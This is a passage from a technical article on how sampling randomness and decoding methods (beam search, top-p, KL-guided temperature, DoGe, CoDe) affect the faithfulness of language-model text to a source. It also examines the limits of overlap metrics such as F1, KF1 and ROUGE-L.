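For decoding, though, a detector doesn't have to be very precise. If it wrongly flags a harmless adjective, the program takes the most probable adjective and loses a little variety. If it misses a name, the risk of error there is unchanged. A developer could therefore set the detector to flag far too many tokens and still keep some of the variety of sampling. No such setting can fix a false name that the model ranks first, because taking the most probable name makes the error certain. In that case the program would need to respond to the flag in another way, such as by looking the fact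 up or leaving it out.

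## Whether randomness pulls text away from its source, and what F1 scores show

When a model looks up a fact, what it writes next should agree with the source it found. Much of the evidence that sampling weakens this agreement comes from research on dialogue and summarisation between 2021 and 2023. A good part of it consists of F1 scores, which measure how many words two texts share. A drop in F1 under sampling is hard to interpret, because the model may have contradicted its source, strayed from it, or put the same content in different words.

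### What F1 counts

Precision here is the share of the reply's words that also occur in the source, and recall is the share of the source's words that also occur in the reply. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length of both texts. For example, the source "Barack Obama was born in Honolulu in 1961" has eight words.

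| Reply | Shared words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama was born in 1961 | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Obama was born in 1962 | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Obama was not born in Honolulu | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| The 44th president comes from Hawaii | 0 of 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third reply contradicts the source but scores almost as high as the first, because "not" is only one unmatched word among six. The last reply scores zero, even though it is true and follows from the source if you know that Obama was the 44th president and that Honolulu is in Hawaii.

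The wrong year lowers the score by 0.15, as much as the harmless substitution in "Obama was born during 1961", which also scores 0.62. "I love him! Obama was born in 1961" is correct too, but the three extra words lower its score to 0.63.

Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, used the formula in three ways. Plain F1 compares a model's reply with the reply a human wrote at the same point in the conversation. Knowledge F1 (KF1) compares it with the passage on which the human based that reply. Rare F1 also compares it with the human reply but counts only infrequent words, because a model can raise its plain F1 just by using common words such as "was" and "in". Shuster and colleagues ranked words by their frequency in the human messages and dropped the most common ones, which together make up about half of all running text.

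Rare F1 gives more weight to a wrong name or date. If the Obama sentence were the human reply, and only names and years counted as rare, "Obama was born in 1961" would score 0.67 and the same reply with 1962 would score 0.33. But the reply that denies Honolulu would also score 0.67, because "not" is too common to count.

### Beam search and sampling on Wizard of Wikipedia

Shuster and colleagues worked mainly with Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of 22,311 conversations between pairs of crowd workers on 1,365 topics. One worker in each pair, the "wizard", could read Wikipedia passages during the chat, and the dataset records which passage each of the wizard's replies used. The models, all versions of the 400-million-parameter model BART, generated the wizard's replies. One version used only the conversation. The other two, RAG and FiD-RAG, also retrieved five passages from Wikipedia and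 differed in how they combined them.

| Decoding | No retrieval, F1 | No retrieval, KF1 | RAG, F1 | RAG, KF1 | FiD-RAG, F1 | FiD-RAG, KF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 20.9 | 17.6 | 23.1 | 26.5 | 22.8 | 27.8 |
| Top-p, p = 0.3 | 20.6 | 16.0 | 23.0 | 24.0 | 22.5 | 23.5 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 17.1 | 13.6 | 19.3 | 19.3 | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.0 | 14.4 | 19.8 | 19.0 | 20.2 | 19.9 |

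(These scores run from 0 to 100, so the 0.77 above would appear as 77.)

At a p of 0.3, sampling scored within 0.3 points of beam search on F1 but 1.6 to 4.3 points lower on KF1. Shuster and colleagues took this to mean that low-p sampling still produces fluent replies but hallucinates more. With p at 0.9 or k at 10, both scores fell clearly.

They had some reason to read KF1 this way. Colleagues from their laboratory rated 100 replies from each of nine models for hallucination, and across the models KF1 correlated at −0.95 with those ratings, against −0.55 for plain F1. BART without retrieval hallucinated in 68% of its replies, while none of the other models exceeded 22%, so it probably accounts for much of the correlation. A comparison within FiD-RAG is more convincing. With 25 passages instead of 5, its F1 on new topics rose slightly, from 22.0 to 22.7, but its KF1 fell from 25.5 to 22.3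 and its hallucination rate rose from 8% to 20%.

Still, the decoding comparison has several problems. Beam search had to write at least 20 tokens and could not repeat any three-word sequence. Length alone can change KF1 a lot. A reply made up of only 10 words copied from a 27-word passage scores 54, and one made up of 20 scores 85. Shorter sampled replies would therefore have a lower KF1 even if every word were faithful.

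KF1 is also an imperfect measure of contextual faithfulness in this experiment, because it compares the reply with the human's passage, not with the passages the model retrieved. A reply that faithfully reports a different retrieved passage therefore loses points. A retriever of the type in the table found the human's sentence among its five passages for only 38% of replies.

The most serious gap is that the table has no row for greedy decoding. Beam search has no randomness and also compares many possible texts, and either difference from sampling could explain its lead.

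### Most of the gap comes from search

In *PICK* (2023), Wilie, Xu and colleagues included greedy decoding in a similar comparison. They trained two small models, GPT-2 (2019) and T5-small (2020), on the same Wizard of Wikipedia conversations and always gave them the human's passage. The results below are for topics that also occurred in training.

| Decoding | GPT-2, F1 | GPT-2, KF1 | T5, F1 | T5, KF1 |
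|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 32.6 | 48.6 | 35.6 | 56.0 |
| Beam search, width 10 | 35.8 | 68.9 | 37.7 | 81.8 |
| Top-p, p = 0.5 | 31.2 | 46.2 | 35.1 | 55.3 |
| Top-k, k = 3 | 29.0 | 39.7 | 33.3 | 49.3 |

Switching from greedy decoding to top-p sampling lowered KF1 by 2.4 points in GPT-2 and 0.7 in T5, while switching from greedy decoding to beam search raised it by 20 and 26 points. Neither greedy decoding nor beam search is random, so most of beam search's lead over top-p sampling comes from the search rather than from the absence of randomness.

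Top-k sampling lost more, between 7 and 9 points, even with a k of only 3. That setting always lets the model choose among three tokens, whereas top-p sampling at 0.5 often leaves only one.

Beam search probably gains so much because copying makes a text very probable as a whole. Once a model has begun to copy a sentence, each following word is almost certain. Suppose a copied reply starts with a token of probability 0.3 and every later token has 0.98, while a freely worded reply starts at 0.4 and continues at 0.7. After ten tokens, the copy has a probability of 0.25 and the free reply has 0.016. Greedy decoding picks the more probable first token and so produces the free reply, while beam search keeps both candidates and ends up with the copy.

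If this explanation is right, the very high KF1 scores under beam search reflect copying at least as much as faithfulness.

### When a higher score means copying

Shuster and colleagues also scored human replies against the passages the humans had used, and the replies scored 35.9 on KF1. BART scored 61.2 when given the same passages, and T5 with beam search scored 81.8 in the later experiment. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that small language models from around 2020 were far more faithful to their sources than people were.

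Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, had two linguists compare 200 of the wizards' replies with their source passages and found that 62% contained something the passage didn't support. They used a strict standard, which counted even an opinion, a personal memory or a true fact from elsewhere as hallucination. About half of the cases were personal disclosures, such as opinions and memories.

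This makes plain F1 a weaker sign of faithfulness, because a model gets credit for matching whatever the human wrote. In one conversation, the wizard replied to a question about Elvis Presley with "My grandpa heard Elvis sing it live in Memphis." To get a perfect F1 on this reply, a model would have to make up the same story about a grandfather.

KF1 avoids that problem but gives its highest score to a reply that repeats the passage word for word. Dziri and colleagues looked at CTRL, a model trained to stay close to the passage. Only 36% of its replies contained unsupported content, compared with 81% for an ordinary GPT-2. But the linguists labelled another 42% "uncooperative", meaning that they didn't fit the conversation, although the passage supported them. Most of these copied large parts of the passage.

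The *PICK* paper opens with a mild case. The user mentions that the singer Axl Rose was known for throwing tantrums, and beam search produces "He was known for throwing tantrums", which only repeats the user. Wilie and colleagues used KF1 and a relevance score to choose among several candidates, and got a reply about media outlets ranking Rose among the greatest singers ever. That reply is faithful to the passage and more informative, but it is a slightly odd answer to a remark about tantrums.

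The scores also depend heavily on the length of the passage, so they can't be compared across datasets. Passages average 27 words in Wizard of Wikipedia and 215 in CMU-DoG, a set of conversations about films. A 15-word reply copied entirely from a passage of average length would score 71 in the first dataset and 13 in the second. Human replies in CMU-DoG scored 5.2.

For *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (2021), annotators sorted about 12,000 model replies by whether the source passage fully supported them. On average, supported replies scored higher than unsupported ones. But unsupported replies that reused long stretches of the passage scored higher than supported replies that paraphrased it. This held for F1 and every other automatic score in that comparison, including several that use a language model to compare meanings. Sampled replies with new wording therefore tend to score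 lower, whether or not they are faithful.

### What human raters found

Human readers can tell a paraphrase from an error. In *Neural Path Hunter*, Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2 on conversations about films, books, music and sport. They gave the model a few facts in the form "Charlie and the Chocolate Factory, written by, Roald Dahl", rather than a passage. They generated 300 replies with each decoding method, and three annotators judged each reply. A reply was a hallucination if it contained a factual claim that the supplied facts didn't support, and generic if it claimed nothing in particular.

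| Decoding | Hallucinated (%) | Faithful (%) | Generic (%) | Fits the conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 21.3 | 69.0 | 9.7 | 81.7 |
| Beam search | 25.7 | 68.0 | 6.3 | 83.3 |
| Top-p, p = 0.5 | 33.0 | 59.9 | 7.0 | 87.7 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 31.7 | 64.7 | 3.7 | 83.7 |
| Top-k, k = 20 | 40.3 | 55.0 | 4.7 | 80.3 |

Greedy decoding produced hallucinations least often, and top-k sampling produced them almost twice as often. With 300 replies per row, chance could easily explain the 4-point difference between greedy decoding and beam search, but it is unlikely to explain the 10-point difference between greedy decoding and top-p at 0.9.

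Greedy decoding also produced the most generic replies, which can't be wrong, but this explains little of its advantage. Without generic replies, the hallucination rate is 24% for greedy decoding and 33% for top-p at 0.9, so the gap shrinks only from 10 points to 9.

Hallucination did not rise steadily with randomness. Top-p sampling at 0.5 did no better than at 0.9, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. Dziri and colleagues suggest a trade-off between diversity and faithfulness, but they measured diversity only indirectly, by how few replies were generic, and the trade-off holds only loosely on that measure.

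Beam search raised KF1 by 20 points or more in the *PICK* experiment, but annotators in this study did not find its output more faithful than that of greedy decoding. The datasets differ, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but they fit the suspicion that much of the extra KF1 comes from copying.

Most of the hallucinations introduced something, such as a film or an author, that was not in the supplied facts. Under every method, far fewer misused the supplied facts, for instance by crediting a director with producing the wrong film. The training data may explain this. Dziri and colleagues found that 55% of the human replies in the dataset mentioned people or works that the supplied facts didn't support, and a model trained on these replies learns to do the same.

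Sampling at temperature 1 reproduces the habits of the training data more closely than greedy decoding does. If people add unsupported details half the time, a well-calibrated model that samples from its full distribution will too, while greedy decoding may leave most of them out. Some of the harm from sampling in these experiments may therefore come from imitating how people write. Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because the GPT-2 in the 2022 audit, sampling with p = 0.6, added unsupported content in 81% of its replies to Wizard of Wikipedia conversations, compared with 62% for humans.

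### The same question in summarisation

Unsupported content is more clearly an error in a summary than in a conversation. *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared decoding methods on two datasets of news articles, using a version of BART trained for each dataset. Crowd workers checked 200 summaries for each method on each dataset.

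The table also gives ROUGE-L, a score similar to F1 that compares a summary with one written by a human. It measures the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

| Decoding | CNN/DM, no factual error (%) | CNN/DM, ROUGE-L | XSum, no factual error (%) | XSum, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 92.5 | 30.9 | 45.0 | 36.2 |
| Beam search, width 10 | 98.0 | 30.0 | 43.5 | 37.1 |
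| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 81.5 | 27.6 | 32.0 | 31.2 |

Top-p sampling produced fewer error-free summaries than greedy decoding on both datasets, by 11 and 13 points. Workers also judged its summaries the least informative. Overlap fell too, so here a lower score coincided with real errors.

Overlap with the human summaries did not reliably show whether greedy decoding or beam search was more accurate, though. On CNN/DM, beam search had the lower ROUGE-L but the higher share of error-free summaries. On XSum, it had the higher ROUGE-L but the lower share of error-free summaries, though accuracy differed by only 1.5 points. One reason for the mismatch is that the human summaries also contain errors. Wan and colleagues cite earlier work that found unsupported content in more than 70% of them, so a model that leaves out such content gets a lower score.

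The XSum figure for sampling may be unreliable. Wan and colleagues also ran BART with p at 0.1, which should be almost identical to greedy decoding, and got automatic scores about as bad as at 0.9, so something may have gone wrong with that set of summaries. The CNN/DM results don't have this anomaly and show how the effect grows with p. The right-hand column gives the share of summary sentences in which a separate checking model, DAE, found a relation between words that the article didn't support.

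| Decoding, CNN/DM | ROUGE-L | Sentences with an unsupported relation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 30.9 | 8.2 |
| Top-p, p = 0.3 | 30.8 | 8.4 |
| Top-p, p = 0.5 | 30.4 | 10.1 |
| Top-p, p = 0.7 | 29.4 | 12.6 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 27.6 | 21.6 |

The rate barely changes up to a p of 0.3. Most of the increase comes between 0.7 and 0.9, where sampling begins to include unlikely tokens. The rate for PEGASUS, a second summarisation model, followed the same curve on this dataset, rising from 15% with greedy decoding to 29% at a p of 0.9.

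These are all small, old models, each trained for a single task. Results for newer models come from other kinds of tests. On Roig's document questions, for example, changing the temperature usually shifted accuracy by about 2 points.

### A different F-score, for topic and diversity

Some dialogue researchers wanted one number for both sides of the trade-off, and they also called it an F score. It has nothing to do with shared words. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Diversifying Topic-Coherent Response Generation for Natural Multi-turn Conversations*, combined a diversity score D with a topic-coherence score C:

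F = (1 + β²) × D × C / (β² × D + C)

D is the number of distinct words, or distinct word pairs, in a reply divided by its length. C is 1 minus the divergence between the average topic weights of the words in the conversation and those of the words in the reply. Diversity counts for more when β (beta) is below 1, and topic coherence counts for more when it is above 1.

The choice of β can change which model ranks first. The table compares four models on technical-support chats, with D measured on word pairs. THRED is the model Hu and colleagues proposed.

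| Model | D | C | F, β = 0.5 | F, β = 1 | F, β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEQ2SEQ | 0.956 | 0.728 | 0.900 | 0.827 | 0.786 |
| HRED | 0.903 | 0.762 | 0.870 | 0.826 | 0.800 |
| VHRED | 0.970 | 0.709 | 0.904 | 0.819 | 0.773 |
| THRED | 0.971 | 0.725 | 0.909 | 0.830 | 0.786 |

HRED ranks last when diversity has more weight than coherence, and first when coherence has more. On a second dataset of everyday conversations, SEQ2SEQ scored higher than THRED when β was 0.5 or 1, and lower when β was 1.5.

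Hu and colleagues used beam search for every model, so their results contain no information about sampling. But the same arithmetic would apply to a comparison of decoding methods. Suppose greedy decoding has a diversity of 0.5 and a coherence of 0.9, and sampling has 0.8 and 0.6. With β at 1, sampling scores higher, at 0.69 to 0.64. Raising β to 1.5 gives coherence more weight, so greedy decoding scores higher on the same texts, at 0.72 to 0.65.

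The scale is also somewhat arbitrary. The divergence between two topic profiles has no upper limit, so C could in principle be negative. Building the topics differently would change the size of C, and therefore the balance between the two halves of the formula. Reporting D and C separately avoids this problem. But C would still measure only whether a reply stays on topic, which "Obama was born in 1962" does even though he was born in 1961.

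### Drift, error or rewording

The Obama sentence shows why a drop in overlap can't settle what went wrong. The reply "Obama was born in 1961" scores 0.77. Each of these sampled alternatives would score less:

- "Obama was born in 1962" is an error and scores 0.62.
- "Obama came into the world in 1961" is a rewording and scores 0.40.
- "Obama married Michelle Robinson in 1992" is true but has drifted from the source, and scores 0.29.

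The only false reply has the highest score of the three. A fall in average F1 could come from any mixture of them.

In the *Neural Path Hunter* experiment, which used older models, human raters judged that between 80% and 88% of replies fitted the conversation, depending on the method, and top-p at 0.5 had the highest share. Those replies stayed on topic but added names and titles that the supplied facts didn't contain, some of which may have been correct. However, conversational replies are short and leave little room for the gradual drift that can occur in long texts.

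The crowd workers counted more factual errors in the summaries under sampling. So rewording can't fully explain the lower overlap there, though it probably explains some of it.

A substantial rise in errors can also produce only a small drop in F1. Suppose a 15-word reply shares ten words with a 27-word passage, which gives a KF1 of 48. If sampling replaces one of the shared words with a wrong name, the score falls to 43. If this happens in one reply out of eight, the average over all replies falls by only 0.6 points. T5 lost about as much between greedy decoding and top-p at 0.5. For the same change of method in GPT-2, annotators in *Neural Path Hunter* found hallucinations in 12% more of the replies.

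So KF1 can exaggerate the effect of randomness, because it penalises paraphrase, or understate it, because it gives a wrong name no more weight than any other word. Which error is larger depends on the data and can't be determined from the score alone.

### Measures that compare meaning

The simplest fix is to drop recall, as K-Precision does. It measures the share of the reply's words that occur in the passage, so a short reply isn't penalized for leaving most of the passage out. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) proposed K-Precision and tested it on 544 answers from four models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Human annotators had judged whether the supplied passage fully supported each answer. The table gives the rank correlation of several measures with those judgements.

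| Measure | Correlation with human judgement |
|---|---|
| KF1 | −0.10 |
| Classifier trained on dialogue | 0.11 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 0.24 |
| Q², which asks and answers questions | 0.29 |
| K-Precision | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.55 |

KF1 did slightly worse than a random number would have. Shuster and colleagues reported a correlation of −0.95 between KF1 and hallucination, but they compared the averages of nine systems, most of which differed in how they used retrieved passages. The comparison here is between single answers of very different lengths. A five-word answer taken entirely from a 100-word passage has a KF1 of 10, while a 40-word answer with 30 words from the passage and 10 that aren't in it scores 43. K-Precision ranks them correctly, at 100 and 75.

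K-Precision still only counts words. It gives "Obama was not born in Honolulu" a score of 0.83 and the answer with the wrong year 0.80, and copying the entire passage gets a perfect score. In one test case, the passage gave a dragonfly's top speed as 22 to 34 miles per hour and its cruising speed as about 10. GPT-3.5 answered with "around 30" and "10-15", which annotators marked as only partly supported. Many partly supported answers stay close to the passage's wording but change a detail.

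Entailment models handle negation directly because they classify whether one text follows from another. A good one should reject the denial of Honolulu. Whether it accepts "The 44th president comes from Hawaii" depends on how much outside knowledge it uses, and a strict standard of faithfulness might require it to reject the sentence. The entailment classifiers of 2021 were weak, however. In *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, the best one sorted replies into supported, unsupported and generic with an F1 of 46 (calculated over labels, not words). These classifiers also tended to accept unsupported replies that copied a lot from the source.

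Q² checks a reply by turning it into questions. From the reply "Obama was born in 1962", it generates a question such as "When was Obama born?", finds the answer 1961 in the source, and compares the two years. A wrong year then counts as a failed answer rather than as one wrong word in five. Of the automatic scores in the 2021 comparison, only Q² still clearly separated supported from unsupported replies when the wording was new, which is the case that matters most for sampled text. But it did not distinguish generic replies from unsupported ones, and it did worse than K-Precision on the question-answering data.

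Newer measures, such as the FactScore that Luo and colleagues used to test Dynamic Focus Decoding, split a text into separate claims and check each against a source. Rewording a claim doesn't lower the score if the checker can still match it to the source, and a wrong year makes one claim false however long the text is. Researchers should report the number of supported claims as well as the share, since a method can raise the share by producing less text. Roig's document tests ask for facts that each have one known answer, so nobody has to judge free text. That works for questions, but a summary or a conversation has no single right answer to compare with.

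## Adjusting randomness to a supplied source

When a model writes from a document, the document determines some words, such as a birth year, and leaves others open, such as the choice between "famous" and "renowned". The model's uncertainty alone doesn't distinguish the two kinds of word, but a program can also compute the next-token probabilities twice, once with the source in the prompt and once without it. If the probabilities differ, the source matters for that token.

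Three methods build on this comparison. KL-divergence guided temperature sampling lowers the temperature where the probabilities differ. DoGe uses both the comparison and the model's confidence to switch between random and deterministic choices. CoDe blends the two sets of probabilities and uses no randomness.

### A temperature that falls where the source matters

Chang, Reitter and colleagues (2023), in *KL-Divergence Guided Temperature Sampling*, wanted to keep the diversity of a high temperature without losing the link to the source. At each step, the method works as follows:

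1. The model computes the probabilities p from the full prompt, including the source.
2. It computes the probabilities q from the same prompt and the same reply so far, but without the source.
3. The program measures how far apart p and q are, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
4. It sets the temperature from that number and draws the next token from p.

The temperature rule is

T = T₀ × (1/2)^(KL(p‖q) / σ)

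T₀ is the highest temperature the method can use. As in Dynamic Focus Decoding, the temperature halves each time the divergence rises by σ, but this method compares two prompts instead of the layers of a model. The developer also has to mark which part of the prompt is the source. According to the notes on the released code, *T5X implementation for the KL-divergence guided temperature sampling*, the developer does this by making the source's token numbers negative. One decoding ignores the minus signs, and the other removes the marked tokens.

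In the example of the leaflet that misprints the Eiffel Tower's year, the model might give 1899 a probability of 0.7 and 1889 a probability of 0.3 with the leaflet, and 0.05 and 0.95 without it. The divergence is then 1.5. If σ is also 1.5 and T₀ is 1, the temperature drops to 0.5, and the chance of the model choosing 1899, the leaflet's year, rises from 70% to 84%. When the model chooses an adjective that the leaflet doesn't affect, the divergence is close to zero and the temperature stays near 1.

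The rule fails in two cases. If the leaflet doesn't mention the architect and the model's probability is spread over several names, hiding the leaflet changes nothing, so the model picks a name at full temperature. This is a serious gap, because most of the hallucinations that annotators found in *Neural Path Hunter* introduced something the supplied facts didn't contain. Like Dynamic Focus Decoding, the rule also can't correct a wrong first choice.

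Chang, Reitter and colleagues tested their method on conversational question answering and summarisation. They found a trade-off between diversity and agreement with the source, and the method did better than top-k and top-p sampling on both tasks.

An outside test was less favourable. Zhang, Bao and Huang (2024), in *EDT*, compared this method with fixed temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 and with their own method, which sets the temperature from the entropy of the probabilities without accounting for where the source matters. They trained Llama 2 13B on each of four tasks and tested it on 1,000 examples per task. Their score measures the distance from an ideal combination of quality and diversity, so lower is better. Quality means overlap with a reference text, and diversity means low overlap between several outputs for the same input. The table shows each method's best score across all settings.

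| Task | Fixed temperature | KL-guided | Entropy-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 12.19 | 12.18 | 11.61 |
| Questions in conversation | 16.01 | 16.15 | 16.24 |
| Single questions | 12.44 | 12.66 | 12.15 |
| English to Chinese | 19.73 | 19.94 | 19.60 |

KL-guided sampling did about as well as a fixed temperature. On a rescaled version of the score, it did clearly better at answering questions in conversation (22.3 against 26.4) and about as well on the other three tasks.

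An example in the same paper suggests why. On the rescaled score, the KL-guided method did best on summaries when it barely changed the temperature. Its best setting had a σ of 300, at which even a divergence of 10 lowers the temperature by only about 2%. The five summaries it produced of an article about former Brazilian president Michel Temer were identical to those at a fixed temperature of 0.5. The values of σ that Chang, Reitter and colleagues had used did change the temperature, but in this test they made the outputs for each input nearly identical.

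This counts against the method as a way to balance overlap and variety, but it is weak evidence about faithfulness. The article was about Temer's arrest, yet under each of the three methods, one of the five summaries said he had died aged 77. The entropy-based set contained this invention even though its overlap score was much higher than that of the other two (24.7 against 15.0).

### DoGe: sampling when the model is confident

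*A Factuality and Diversity Reconciled Decoding Method for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces DoGe, which hides the source passage from the model for part of each reply. Models tend to copy a passage they can see, so hiding it should produce fresher wording. Without the passage, the model may get facts wrong, so DoGe hides it only where that seems safe.

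It measures confidence from the probability of the top token, p_max, and the entropy H in bits:

confidence = √(p_max / (H + 1))

The program computes the model's confidence with and without the source. If confidence without the source exceeds a preset threshold, or if showing the source lowers confidence, the program samples from the probabilities without the source, using top-p at 0.9. Otherwise, it shows the source and chooses deterministically among the four most probable tokens. This choice depends partly on probability, but it also favours tokens that attend strongly to the source or bring the reply closer to the source's meaning, and penalises tokens that resemble what the reply already contains.

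When the model is confident, top-p sampling has few tokens to choose from, and often only one.

The rule can also treat years and adjectives differently, at least when the source gives the year. Suppose that without the source, the candidates for each have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so confidence is 0.45 in both cases. If the source raises one year's probability to 0.95, confidence rises to 0.86 and DoGe chooses deterministically. DoGe samples the adjective if the source makes that choice slightly less certain.

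In the leaflet example, though, DoGe would rely on the model's memory. Adding the leaflet changes the top token from 1889 to 1899 and lowers confidence from 0.86 to 0.61. Because confidence drops, DoGe leaves the leaflet out and writes 1889, which is true but unfaithful to the leaflet. Yang and colleagues present a proof that every faithful reply is factual, but it holds only if the source is true.

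The tests of DoGe used Llama 2 7B Chat and the human-chosen passages from Wizard of Wikipedia. A classifier judged whether each reply was faithful to its passage, and GPT-4 judged 200 of the replies for factual accuracy. The results are for topics that also occur in the dataset's training conversations. Two rows show DoGe with one of its parts removed.

| Decoding | Distinct word pairs (%) | Faithful (%) | Factual (%) |
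|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 40.3 | 31.5 | 87.0 |
| Beam search | 41.9 | 42.8 | 87.5 |
| Top-p | 44.6 | 25.3 | 81.5 |
| Factual-nucleus | 43.1 | 26.4 | 84.0 |
| DoGe, switching without re-ranking | 45.0 | 31.0 | 86.0 |
| DoGe, re-ranking without switching | 45.4 | 43.7 | 87.5 |
| DoGe, complete | 49.6 | 43.9 | 87.5 |

Complete DoGe was the most faithful method here and more varied than greedy decoding, beam search or either kind of sampling. But nearly all of its faithfulness comes from re-ranking, which involves no randomness. Greedy decoding also trails DoGe by 12 points, so randomness does not explain the whole gap of almost 19 points between DoGe and top-p.

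The results for switching without re-ranking are more informative about randomness. The replies are as varied as those from top-p sampling and almost as faithful and factual as those from greedy decoding. The pattern was the same on FaithDial, a version of these conversations in which annotators removed unsupported content from the human replies. GPT-4 judged 89.0% of replies factual with either switching alone or greedy decoding, against 79.5% with top-p. Switching also hides the source at some steps, which should, if anything, make replies less faithful. So this is fairly good evidence that the harm depends on where in a reply the randomness is used.

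This evidence is weakened by the table including only one top-p setting, since a smaller p might have come closer to the same balance. The diversity score also compares replies to different conversations, not several replies to the same message.

### CoDe: more varied wording without randomness

Yang, Si and Lin (2025), in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, dropped the sampling altogether. Their method, CoDe, blends the model's scores (the logits) with and without the source:

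blended score = w × score with source + (1 − w) × score without source

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. It is higher when the model is more confident with the source than without it, and when the two sets of probabilities differ more. If the two sets are identical, w is 0.75 with the paper's settings. The program then re-ranks the most probable tokens by how closely they match the source and how strongly they attend to it, and picks the highest-ranked one.

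The re-ranking is necessary because blending pulls the text towards the model's memory. In the leaflet example, w is about two thirds, and the chance of the leaflet's year drops from 0.70 to 0.40. Yang, Si and Lin illustrate the problem with Michael Jordan's career, where the model's memory makes "14 seasons" more likely but the source gives 15. Re-ranking changes the 14 to 15.

CoDe was compared with ten other decoding methods. The results below are for Llama 2 7B Chat on FaithDial. "Faithful" is the share of replies that were not flagged by a model trained to detect hallucinations. The "own wording" score is higher when a reply uses the source's words without copying long passages.

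| Decoding | Word diversity | Own wording | Faithful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 31.4 | 30.0 | 86.9 |
| Beam search | 30.8 | 25.6 | 89.3 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 36.2 | 34.5 | 75.3 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 35.6 | 34.3 | 79.7 |
| Factual-nucleus | 34.1 | 32.9 | 82.0 |
| Context-aware decoding | 29.2 | 21.7 | 90.4 |
| CoDe | 35.6 | 29.9 | 90.8 |

CoDe matched top-p sampling on word diversity and scored 11 points higher on faithfulness. The title's claim to have broken the trade-off is only partly right, because CoDe copied about as much as greedy decoding and more than both kinds of ordinary sampling. As with DoGe, the faithfulness depends on the re-ranking. Without it, the share of faithful replies fell to 85.5%, slightly below greedy decoding.

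Five annotators compared replies in 200 conversations. They judged CoDe's replies more natural than those from top-p sampling 1.9 times as often as the reverse. They also found CoDe more faithful than the other methods they compared it with.

Yang, Si and Lin repeated the test on five other models, all from 2023 or 2024. The loss from sampling varied greatly between models, which makes this the most useful part of the paper for judging how much randomness matters.

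| Model | Faithful, greedy (%) | Faithful, top-k (%) | Faithful, CoDe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 86.9 | 75.3 | 90.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 89.8 | 87.0 | 91.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.2 | 91.5 | 94.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90.5 | 85.4 | 92.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2 | 88.7 | 92.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.9 | 91.6 | 92.6 |

Sampling lowered Llama 2's faithfulness score by almost 12 points and the largest Qwen model's by 0.3. Within the Qwen family, larger models lost steadily less. On a second measure of faithfulness, based on entailment, the largest Qwen model's score also fell only slightly, by 0.4 points, but Llama 3.1's fell more, from 46.6 to 42.9.

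The benefit of sampling also shrank, from a 4.8-point increase in word diversity in Llama 2 to 0.7 points in Qwen2.5 14B. Perhaps the larger model puts most of its probability on one token at most steps, so sampling and greedy decoding usually select the same token. Whatever the reason, a method that controls randomness can offer little improvement on such a model.

### Giving the source more weight

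Context-aware decoding, one of CoDe's baselines, uses the same two sets of probabilities, but to exaggerate the difference that the source makes. This is equivalent to setting w above 1 in CoDe's formula, so that the score without the source is subtracted. Context-Fidelity Boosting, a 2026 method, also gives more weight to tokens that the source supports.

Adding weight to the source differs from reducing randomness. Suppose the leaflet raises the model's probability for 1899 from 0.05 to only 0.4, and 1889 has the remaining probability in both cases.

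| Change | Chance of the leaflet's year (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Halving the temperature | 31 |
| Greedy decoding | 0 |
| Context-aware decoding, w = 1.5 | 70 |

Any reduction in randomness makes the model less faithful here, because it still gives 1889 the highest probability. Context-aware decoding changes which year is most probable, so it can improve even greedy decoding, which has no randomness to remove. Developers can still sample from the adjusted probabilities at any temperature. If the method makes the text more faithful, the earlier errors probably came from the model relying more on its training data than on the source, rather than from randomness.

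Question-answering results in the CoDe paper support this. Natural Questions pairs real search queries with passages that contain the answer. NQ-SWAP replaces the answer in each passage with a different one, so a model has to rely on the passage rather than its memory.

| Decoding, Llama 2 7B Chat | Natural Questions, correct (%) | NQ-SWAP, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 32.5 | 26.3 |
| Factual-nucleus | 24.4 | 18.7 |
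| Context-aware decoding | 34.0 | 31.9 |
| CoDe | 34.5 | 31.6 |

Context-aware decoding scored 1.5 points higher than greedy decoding with the original passages and 5.6 points higher with the altered ones, as expected if it works by overriding the model's memory. Randomness also did harm, since factual-nucleus sampling scored about 8 points below greedy decoding on both sets. But greedy decoding, which has no randomness, still failed on nearly three quarters of the altered passages, so no temperature rule can fix those failures.

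### What these methods cost

All the methods that compare probabilities with and without the source need two predictions for every token. Zhang, Bao and Huang report that using a single prediction cuts GPU memory use roughly in half. The slowdown can be modest if both predictions run in parallel. DoGe was only slightly slower than beam search and faster than two other methods that re-rank tokens at every step.

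Access is a bigger obstacle. The program needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each step, and DoGe and CoDe also need the model's internal attention values. A developer can get these from a model with downloadable weights, but someone who can't set a commercial model's temperature can't vary it from token to token.

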